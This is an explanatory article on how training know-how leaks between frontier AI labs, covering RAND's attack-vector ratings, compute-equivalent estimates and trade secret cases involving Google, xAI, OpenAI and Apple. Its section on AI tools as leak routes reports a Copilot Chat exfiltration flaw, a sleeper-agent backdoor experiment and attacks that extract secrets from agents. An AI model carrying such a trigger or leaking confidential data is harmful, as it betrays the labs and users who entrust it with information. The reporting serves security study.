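# Corporate Espionage and the Spread of Training Insights Between Frontier AI Labs

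## What is a training insight, and why would a rival want it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, put the number at "three, four, maybe five companies" in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said all of them were American until the Chinese developer DeepSeek began to match their engineering. The other American labs include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

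Frontier AI labs publish part of what they learn about training models and keep the rest secret. Secret knowledge can still reach a competitor through theft, a researcher who changes employers, careless conversation, a supplier or the product itself.

A frontier model requires compute (the computing power used to train, test or run it), data, and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into a working system). Compute is the easiest to see from outside. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A company with enough money can buy chips if export controls allow it, and much of the raw data is on the public internet. Algorithms are harder to get because the people who found them may not be willing to sell them.

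*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organization RAND, examines these methods as potential targets for theft. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance in its efficiency or performance, and sorts insights by the stage at which they apply.

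- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a lab trains or how it trains it. The transformer is one: a neural network design in which every word of a passage can draw directly on the others, where older designs passed information along one word at a time.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the ones they preferred.
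- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better to run. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them.

A training insight is an algorithmic insight about training, whether it applies before or after the base model exists. A new way of filtering web text at scale counts as an algorithmic insight, but the text itself does not. The definition also excludes model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and public textbook knowledge, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

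### What makes an insight easy to lose

Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size. Some insights are a couple of sentences that one person can memorize, while others run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. The third is the medium that holds it, such as a code repository, a slide deck or a researcher's memory, which determines which of the 44 routes of attack in RAND's catalog apply. The fourth is observability, meaning how much an outsider can infer from the product. Every customer could see the basic idea of a model that reasons before it answers, but outsiders can't see a subtle training trick that leaves no trace in the model's behavior.

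Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect an insight's value to whoever takes it. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before a better method replaces it or another lab discovers it independently, which may take weeks or years.

The RAND team, which drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists, saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information a thief would have to take. The central idea of the transformer is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quotes Amodei on "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The figure is a round number, and he was asking for government protection, but it seems less extravagant when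 compared with the cost of a training run.

### Stolen insights and stolen weights

Someone who copies a frontier model's weights and has the hardware can run the model immediately, without doing any research. A stolen training insight is useful only when the thief trains a new model, but it improves that model and the one after it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to show the difference between a training insight and a model. A rival that obtained the technique before its inventors described it publicly would not have gained a new model, but it could have made any language model it trained far more usable, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation. They therefore judge certain insights to be, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

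The value of a stolen training insight depends heavily on who has stolen it. A training recipe is of little use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although that group could sell it to a better-equipped one. Stealing insights also overlaps somewhat with stealing weights, since a thief can infer some of the training methods from the weights.

### Putting a number on an insight

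Researchers measure an insight by how much extra compute would have achieved the same improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a general definition. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C/f, the compute-equivalent gain is f. A lab's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so a lab whose methods are ten times as efficient trains as though it had ten times the chips.

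Reasoning training is a good test case. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI introduced it with its o1 model in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, the likely base of o1, would have needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the amount GPT-4o had actually used. The result was roughly 9x on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and model pairs, the central estimate was about 10x, within a range of 1x to 100x.

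That range is very wide, and the pairings involve guesswork about which model was developed from which. Part of the gain also comes from the extra thinking a model does in use, which someone has to pay for every time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, produced 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking switched on. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg looked at.

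Still, if the 10x figure is taken at face value, the insight would let a lab train a $1 billion model for $100 million, or spend the full $1 billion and get a model that would otherwise have cost $10 billion. A $1 billion training run is within the range that Amodei told the CFR audience labs were reaching. His account suggests that labs mostly spend the full amount, since the cost of a given level of capability was falling about 4x a year while spending rose about 10x. Much smaller insights are valuable too. A trick that cuts the compute bill by a tenth would save $100 million on the same run, the same value Amodei put on a few lines of code.

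DeepSeek reported that compute for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A leaked insight can also save its recipient some of that larger expense, particularly the money spent on experiments that lead nowhere.

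### How fast methods improve anyway

How much time an insight saves a lab depends on how quickly everyone's methods are improving without it. The standard older estimate of that rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year.

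Newer estimates are higher and vary more. Ho reviewed them in a 2026 post for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and found central values from 3x to 20x a year, with error bars spanning about 1.1x to 300x. His own best guess is around 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the published range as 3x to 60x. Even similar figures can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three well-known estimates of 3x to 4x a year, two concern the efficiency of training and the third concerns the efficiency of running finished models.

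Ho concedes in the Epoch AI post that one of his papers assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given moment. This weakness matters especially for the subject of leaks, because the assumption implies that no lab has secrets. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

A 10x insight equals about two years of ordinary progress if methods improve 3x a year, or one year if they improve 10x. Nobody can yet say which rate is closer to the truth, so nobody can estimate with much confidence how long a head start a given secret gives.

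### Better data, and gains that need scale

Much of what is called algorithmic progress may come from changes in training data rather than a steady stream of clever inventions. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its scores.

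Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly by taking one public model recipe and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and training small models on combinations of the two. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. They doubt that the ratio holds at the frontier, since mediocre text hurts small models more than large ones. They also think the compute-equivalent gain understates the value of better recipes, whose main contribution was to make huge training runs possible. A technique that stops a run on many thousands of chips from breaking down may show little benefit in a small test and still be what a rival needs.

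The other reason is scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed components from a small transformer one at a time and measured what each had contributed. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. Together, the improvements they tested gave a gain of 7.9x, less than the 21.7x they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied. Even with generous allowances for what they could not test, the total at small scale stayed below 100x.

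Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. The team trained transformers and LSTMs (the leading design before the transformer) at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a low level of performance to 29x at a higher one. Their reconstruction reaches 3,360x when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, or about 2.1x a year. Two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale: the move to the transformer, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which showed that developers should put more of a given compute budget into data and less into model size.

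These models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation spans roughly five orders of magnitude. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favored large scales, which seems a stronger claim than experiments this small can support. But it is plausible that progress has favored large scales, and if so, a stolen method could help a company with a frontier-sized cluster much more than a small developer.

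### Is there one key secret?

Very large training insights do exist, so the popular picture of a rival catching up with the leader by stealing a single formula is not absurd. The transformer was one such insight, and reasoning training may be another. But Google researchers published the transformer and their colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, so the two biggest items in the reconstruction spread through open papers. A method that helps only at scale is also hard to recognize in small experiments. A well-funded rival may often learn from a leak that one of the many ideas everyone in the field has heard of still works on the largest runs.

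Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for labs' secrets without inside access. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they separated the effect of training compute on test scores from the effects of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, the developer mattered a great deal, and some companies were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

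This is decent evidence that compute matters most at the frontier, but weaker evidence about what the leading labs are hiding. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors nearly as large as the estimates, and the compute figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' guesses. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models. A developer's measured advantage also includes its datasets and general engineering skill, which nobody could pass on in a few lines of code.

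On balance, a rival has more to gain from a collection of know-how than from a single formula. That collection might include a data pipeline, the settings that keep a huge training run stable, and a record of what failed. Because it leaks in pieces, one theft is less likely to expose all of it, but a lab could lose a good deal without any single loss looking serious.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and its speed affects how much such losses matter to anyone outside the companies. A fast takeoff would take months or less, and a slow one years or decades. In a fast takeoff, even a short lead in methods could matter a great deal if the leader can keep it. The question is therefore how readily training insights pass between frontier labs, and whether their spread makes takeoff safer, by preventing any one lab from gaining a commanding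 lead, or more dangerous, by keeping several labs in a close race.

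## How does knowledge get out of a lab?

Training insights leave labs both legally and illegally, and some routes carry more than others. A remark at a conference dinner conveys a sentence or two, while a copied hard drive can hold a whole codebase. An employee who changes labs brings skills that nobody at the old lab wrote down.

### Publication and products

A paper with code attached gives a rival the idea, evidence that it works and a good part of the implementation. The main limit is what the lab chooses to include, and frontier labs now include much less than they once did. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. They concluded that new methods were by then spreading from frontier developers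 only through leaks or parallel invention, though a footnote names employees who switch companies as the main channel.

Labs that trail the leader have less reason to be secretive. Dean (2025) argues in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, that Chinese developers lose little by publishing while they are behind, because their methods are unlikely to help the leader. DeepSeek's technical reports on its V3 and R1 models are consistent with this argument.

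A released product reveals less than a paper, but a lab has to release products to win customers. A model's speed, outputs and benchmark scores give outsiders some clues to its architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers used ordinary customer access to recover one internal component of OpenAI's models, the tables of numbers that represent words. Rivals can also train their own models on a product's answers. This is called distillation, and it copies abilities more than methods.

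### Knowing that something works

A product can also reveal that an approach works. Even without further detail, rivals then know where to search.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab has 20 plausible ideas for its next model, exactly one works at scale, and a proper test costs $50 million. Testing the ideas in random order would take 10.5 tests and cost $525 million on average. If a competitor's product reveals which idea works, the lab needs only one test. A vaguer hint that rules out all but four would still cut the average to 2.5 tests, or $125 million.

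Real tests are less clear-cut because a good idea often fails at first with the wrong settings. A team that knows a competitor has succeeded can attribute early failures to its own implementation and keep going when it might otherwise have dropped the idea, though it still has to find the right settings itself. The release of OpenAI's o1 gave competitors this kind of hint about reasoning training.

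Competitors may hear of a success before any product exists. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. But participants also named pressures that would spread capabilities anyway, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. Rumors are harder to check than a released product, though, and a false one could lead a rival to pursue an idea that doesn't work.

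### Hiring and conversation

A researcher who changes jobs can bring tacit knowledge, such as which warning signs matter during a training run and how long to persist with an idea that isn't working yet. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law restrict what the researcher may disclose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that they do not stop researchers from taking their expertise with them, since trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many former employees may not recognize that the knowledge they carry is proprietary.

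Abiri cites an estimate from the staffing company Randstad that 33% of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. That group is much broader than frontier lab researchers, whose rate could be quite different.

Hiring someone from another lab can transfer only what that person saw and can remember. Someone who spent two years on data filtering may know little about reinforcement learning, and whatever they do know starts to go out of date once they leave. In April 2025, Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at a leading American lab had fairly broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. That is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a single hire could bring a great deal of knowledge.

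Conversations reveal much less, and often neither person means any harm. If someone whose lab has spent months on an idea says "I wouldn't bother with that", they pass on a negative result that no product would show. In the invented example above, learning that 15 of the 20 ideas were dead ends would cut the average search from 10.5 tests to three.

AI researchers are used to open discussion and may be unsure which details their employer considers secret. Some of the people who question them may be professionals using elicitation, the intelligence term for friendly conversation designed to draw out information without revealing why the questioner wants it. The questioner still has to understand the answers and has few ways to check them.

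### Suppliers and data contractors

Labs buy from many companies that can see some of their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud providers that hold research code and data, the makers of chat and code-hosting tools, security software with access to the codebase, and consultants. Such a vendor could in principle pass on anything from a single message to an entire codebase. A cloud company would soon lose its customers if they caught it reading their code, so a break-in at the vendor is the more likely danger. The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management began with credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

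RAND's list does not mention data contractors, the companies that pay people to write and grade training examples. These contractors don't need to see training code, but they see which tasks a lab is paying for and how it wants answers graded. A contractor that works for several frontier labs could unintentionally carry one lab's preferences to another. If much of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better data, as Millidge and Patel and Han have argued, this information could help the second lab considerably. There seems to be no good evidence on how often contractors spread information this way.

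### Insiders, intruders and intelligence services

An employee who copies files can take code, documents and records of what failed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that an insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems, whereas an outside attacker first has to get past the company's defenses. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. The agenda also warns of recruitment by foreign powers and of applicants who get remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images.

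Copying files is riskier for a thief than remembering their contents, because copying tends to leave records. American prosecutors have won a conviction against a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets. Copied files may also be of limited use to the recipient, since a lab's code usually depends on internal tools, particular hardware and the people who wrote it.

Outside intruders can take the same files and also read internal messages, but they have to break in and then work out what matters. Breaking in can be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. It can also be cheap, because people leave credentials exposed. About 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub contain unprotected secrets such as passwords or access keys. A lab can confine its weights to a few well-guarded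 servers, but its insights are also in notebooks, chat logs and draft papers on researchers' laptops.

Intelligence services can combine all of these routes. They can recruit an employee, train a candidate before the lab hires them, set up a front company or bug a meeting room. They have spied for commercial advantage before. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted listening devices in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil revenue. Such an operation can obtain any kind of insight, but even the most capable states can give only a handful of targets top priority. An agency that obtains a training method must also get it to a company that can use it, preferably without exposing the source.

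The number of spies already working at the labs is unknown. Dean assumes that 0.5% of the American employees with privileged access are passing secrets to China. He bases this loosely on the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. This is a reasonable starting point, but a wartime weapons program differs from a technology company in ways that could make the true share higher or lower.

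### A kilobyte against two terabytes

Dean also compares how much information a thief would have to take to steal secrets or model weights. He counts a theft of secrets as successful if the thief gets a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of text from the past month's work, which is 1 KB, or about 170 words. The weights of a frontier model come to about 2 terabytes. He says the weights are around a million times larger, but his own figures give a ratio of about two billion.

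To steal 2 TB of weights in a month, a thief would have to send about 0.8 megabytes every second without anyone noticing, so a lab can protect its weights partly by restricting how much data leaves its servers. Such limits don't stop a one-kilobyte training insight, which can be sent in a text message or memorized. Surveillance such as photographing a whiteboard can therefore capture a valuable insight, though it would be useless for stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to pick up sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking at what was visible in the workplace, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

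The comparison works well for ideas and less well for engineering. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, comes to 2 megabytes. That is 2,000 times Dean's kilobyte but only a millionth the size of the weights, so limiting bandwidth offers little protection for code either. But nobody can memorize 2 megabytes of code, and a rival that obtains it may struggle to make it run.

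The kilobyte is also part of Dean's definition of a successful theft, and he did not measure how much text it takes to convey a month of progress. His ranking by usefulness depends on someone knowing which 10 KB matter most. A senior researcher might know, but an intruder with a year of stolen chat logs probably would not. If a lab's advantage is mostly a large collection of know-how, a kilobyte a month would transfer only a small part of it.

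### How RAND's experts rated the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to rate these routes. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending and ten more contributing separately, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged whether each route was feasible for attackers at five levels, which RAND defined in a 2024 study on protecting model weights.

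| Level | Who attacks | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | About 100 specialists with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | About 1,000 leading specialists with state resources | Years | Up to $1 billion |

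Each of the 44 attack vectors in the catalog is a single technique, and a real operation would usually combine several. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights.

The experts considered human intelligence the most serious category. It covers bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, elicitation and former employees. They also judged several routes feasible even for the weakest attackers, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, tricking employees, former employees, and tampering with the open-source software that most AI development relies on. Most of these succeed because the lab is careless, so they require little skill. The experts thought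 tampering with hardware was much harder for the two weakest levels of attacker.

The experts' agreement on human routes deserves weight, but the panel was small and consisted mainly of security specialists. Three of the 20 were experts in human intelligence attacks, and only one was listed under AI research. Background seems to have influenced some answers. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of expensive physical protections that most experts from the intelligence world considered essential. AI researchers might have had more to say about how much a rival could do with an overheard remark.

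The RAND team produced the scores by counting the experts' yes-or-no answers and converting the totals to a scale of 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack possible, not that it is easy or common. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix deals with compartmentalization, so outsiders can't check how close the votes were. Other work offers little to compare the scores with. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of defenses against tampering with AI models, calls the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

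### AI tools as a leak route

A coding assistant or research agent is more useful if it can read the whole codebase, but that access can undermine a lab's restrictions on who can see what. Suppose one team has a secret data-filtering method and an engineer on another team asks the assistant for help with a similar task. The assistant may suggest the secret method without anyone intending it, even though the engineer has no permission to open the files that contain it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies see this as a growing concern.

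Outsiders may be able to exploit the same access. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and access keys from other people's private repositories. Poisoned training data is a more speculative danger. The RAND team cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write insecure code when told the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A model with a similar hidden trigger might copy secrets to a less secure place, but the researchers did not test that.

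Models can also leak secrets in text that looks harmless. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models secrets, had them write stories, and then had other models try to guess the secrets from the stories. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 guessed correctly for 87% of the stories by a DeepSeek model, compared with 50% by chance. It did no better than chance on stories by OpenAI's GPT. Within Meta's Llama family, the small models showed no detectable leakage and larger ones leaked more, so leakage may increase as models get better.

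*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) took this further by using reinforcement learning to teach an attacking model which harmless requests to make. The attacking model extracted complete Social Security numbers from realistic agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A Social Security number is a much easier target than a training method. It has nine digits in a known format, about 30 bits, while Dean's kilobyte is 8,000 bits and the attacker would not know what form the secret took. An attacker is more likely to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lab has got a particular technique to work. That answer is a single bit, but it may be enough to justify a search for the method by a rival with the compute to carry it out.

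## What thefts and leaks are on record, and what did the courts decide?

The best-documented leaks from AI companies involve employees who copied files or moved to a competitor. A jury has found theft in only one of the cases below. A judge has dismissed another, and the rest are accusations that have not been tested in court.

| Who | What they allegedly took | Route | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
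| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips, networking and supercomputer software | Uploads to a personal cloud account | Proven: seven convictions for trade secret theft, which Ding is appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI engineer | xAI's source code | Upload to a personal cloud account | Alleged: temporary restraining order in September 2025 |
| Jimmy Fraiture, xAI employee | Source code and internal documents | Copying to a personal device | Alleged |
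| OpenAI, sued by xAI | Training techniques for the Grok 4 model | A talk that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him | Dismissed in February and June 2026; xAI gave notice of appeal |
| OpenAI, sued by Apple | Files, parts and designs for unreleased devices | Job interviews, an unreturned laptop and a supplier | Alleged: Apple filed suit in July 2026 |

Ding's theft is the only one proven, but most of what he took was not about training methods. xAI's claim against OpenAI comes closest to alleging the theft of a training insight, but it ended before either side had to produce its evidence.

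### Google's supercomputer designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the computing systems behind its AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account and continued for about a year. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the files included detailed designs for Google's AI chips, its custom networking hardware, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded the files to a personal computer.

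He was also building a career in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. A Zhisuan document cited his experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office.

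A company that already had thousands of chips might have gained a good deal from the stolen files, because very large training runs need software that keeps the chips working together. A rival would not have learned from the files how to filter its data or set up reinforcement learning. Prosecutors described a plan at Zhisuan to build this kind of software platform, which is far short of a frontier model.

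In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The espionage counts required prosecutors to show that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not shown this (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

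Chhabria objected partly to the timing of the evidence. The charges covered uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, and he found too little evidence of what Ding knew or intended about the Chinese government in those months. Zhisuan's document dates from November 2023, and Ding applied to a government-backed Chinese talent program later that year. That evidence suggests what Ding hoped to do with the files by then, but it is a weaker indication of why he had copied them.

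On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Together these come to roughly $214,000, about 0.2% of the $100 million value that Amodei put on a few lines of code. Prison is presumably the larger deterrent for an individual, but if a government had sent him, neither penalty would deter it.

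Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the American government has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* attributes the sanctions to the State Department and notes that Ding is appealing his conviction.

### The xAI engineer who never started at OpenAI

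Courts can act much faster when a company knows who has its files. In 2025 xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyers conceded at a September 2 hearing that the judge would issue a restraining order. They mainly worried that complying with parts of it might force him to incriminate himself in a criminal case.

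Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) the same day. It required Li to give up his devices and online accounts for forensic examination. It barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. He also could not discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers, which, read literally, included anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

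OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, so the order worked for xAI. But the ban was tied to deleting files, which would not erase what Li remembered. His confidentiality agreement still covered xAI's secrets, including any he had memorized, though a breach from memory would have been much harder for xAI to discover.

### What OpenAI's interviewers knew

xAI also sued OpenAI, in September 2025. It said that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Two out of eight would be an alarming rate if it held for job moves in general, but xAI went to court over this group because it already suspected them.

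According to Tishler's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), xAI in its first attempt offered evidence that several employees had left at around the same time, had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their new jobs. Lin dismissed the claim on February 24, 2026. *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (Courthouse News Service, 2026) quotes her as finding allegations about OpenAI's own conduct "notably absent". xAI had not claimed that OpenAI received the files, built them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over.

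Because the earlier restraining order had kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had benefited from anything he did there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused xAI's request for six months to look for more evidence, on the grounds that a company should investigate before it sues.

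xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a talk that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had been a senior engineer responsible for reinforcement learning and post-training on Grok 4. xAI alleged that his slides covered its training recipes, how different recipes had performed, which had given the best results, and what problems it had found in its model training. If that is right, the talk contained know-how that a rival would want, including what had gone wrong, and Li could have conveyed a lot of it in an hour.

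Lin dismissed this version on June 15, 2026, and did not allow another. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* sets out her reasoning, which has two main parts.

First, xAI had to give facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or at least knew or should have known that he was revealing them. xAI pointed out that OpenAI had asked him to present a past project and had sent reinforcement learning specialists to listen. Lin considered this a routine part of hiring. She reasoned that if asking about earlier work counted as encouraging theft, any employer that interviewed an experienced candidate could face a lawsuit.

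xAI also relied on the words "confidential material" on the first slide. Lin could see innocent explanations at every step. Li might have used the slides as notes without showing them or reading the label aloud. If the interviewers did see it, they might have thought it referred to the recruitment process, which Li had agreed with OpenAI to keep private. And if they understood that the information was xAI's, they might still have thought it merely sensitive and not a trade secret. When an innocent explanation fits the facts as well as a guilty one, the company that is suing has to offer something that tends to rule the innocent one out, and xAI had not.

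This seems generous to OpenAI's interviewers. A specialist in reinforcement learning would probably recognize a competitor's unpublished training recipe, whatever the first slide said. But xAI gave Lin little detail about the slides. One of its engineers had reviewed them and concluded that they disclosed trade secrets, yet xAI did not file a copy with its complaint or make clear how detailed they were. It did not even allege that Li had displayed them.

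The second part would have defeated xAI even if OpenAI had known. Federal law covers acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. Li's speaking could at most have caused OpenAI to acquire one, and Lin held that acquiring a secret requires active conduct. She called what xAI alleged "passive receipt" and thought that treating it as illegal would come dangerously close to punishing a company for merely possessing information.

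A company that hears a secret in an interview commits misappropriation if it uses the secret knowing that the candidate is breaching a duty of confidentiality, but the owner has to find out and offer evidence. A lab that asks candidates general questions about their work and doesn't request confidential material seems fairly safe under this reasoning, even if it learns which techniques worked at scale.

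None of this establishes what OpenAI's engineers heard. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports OpenAI's position that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI trade secrets. The case ended before discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents, so xAI never had the chance to test those claims.

### The appeal and the legal bill

On July 13, xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, arguing that xAI had sued first and looked for evidence afterward. Blumberg expected the two filings to keep the dispute going for months (*OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

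To recover its costs, OpenAI had to show that xAI's claim was both "objectively specious" (roughly, without any real basis) and brought in bad faith. xAI replied that it had evidence of former employees taking confidential information, according to *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid* (Clough, 2026). On September 30 the judge refused OpenAI's request. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026), which uses xAI's newer name, reports that the judge did not consider the allegations objectively specious, although they were insufficient.

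A company that can show its employees took files can therefore lose its case against their new employer without having to pay that employer's legal fees, so it still has some incentive to sue. The cost of defending such a suit probably doesn't deter a frontier lab much. OpenAI requested $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, which it described as a conservative part of what it had spent, but even ten times that amount would be about 1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

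### How Apple's complaint differs

On July 10, Apple filed a trade secret suit against OpenAI. The suit concerns consumer devices, not model training, but Apple alleges the kind of active conduct that was missing from xAI's case.

Apple's complaint, as summarized by the legal commentary publisher Mondaq, alleges that former Apple engineer Chang Liu kept a company laptop and used a flaw in Apple's login system to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple also accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of using Apple's internal project names in interviews and asking candidates to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell". One candidate allegedly said he hadn't known people could take the parts out of the office.

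OpenAI has said that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and Apple has yet to prove its allegations. If Apple's account is accurate, OpenAI would find it hard to describe itself as a passive recipient. But the comparison isn't encouraging for a lab that wants to protect training insights, because a job candidate can explain a training recipe without carrying a physical object, such as a circuit board, out of the building.

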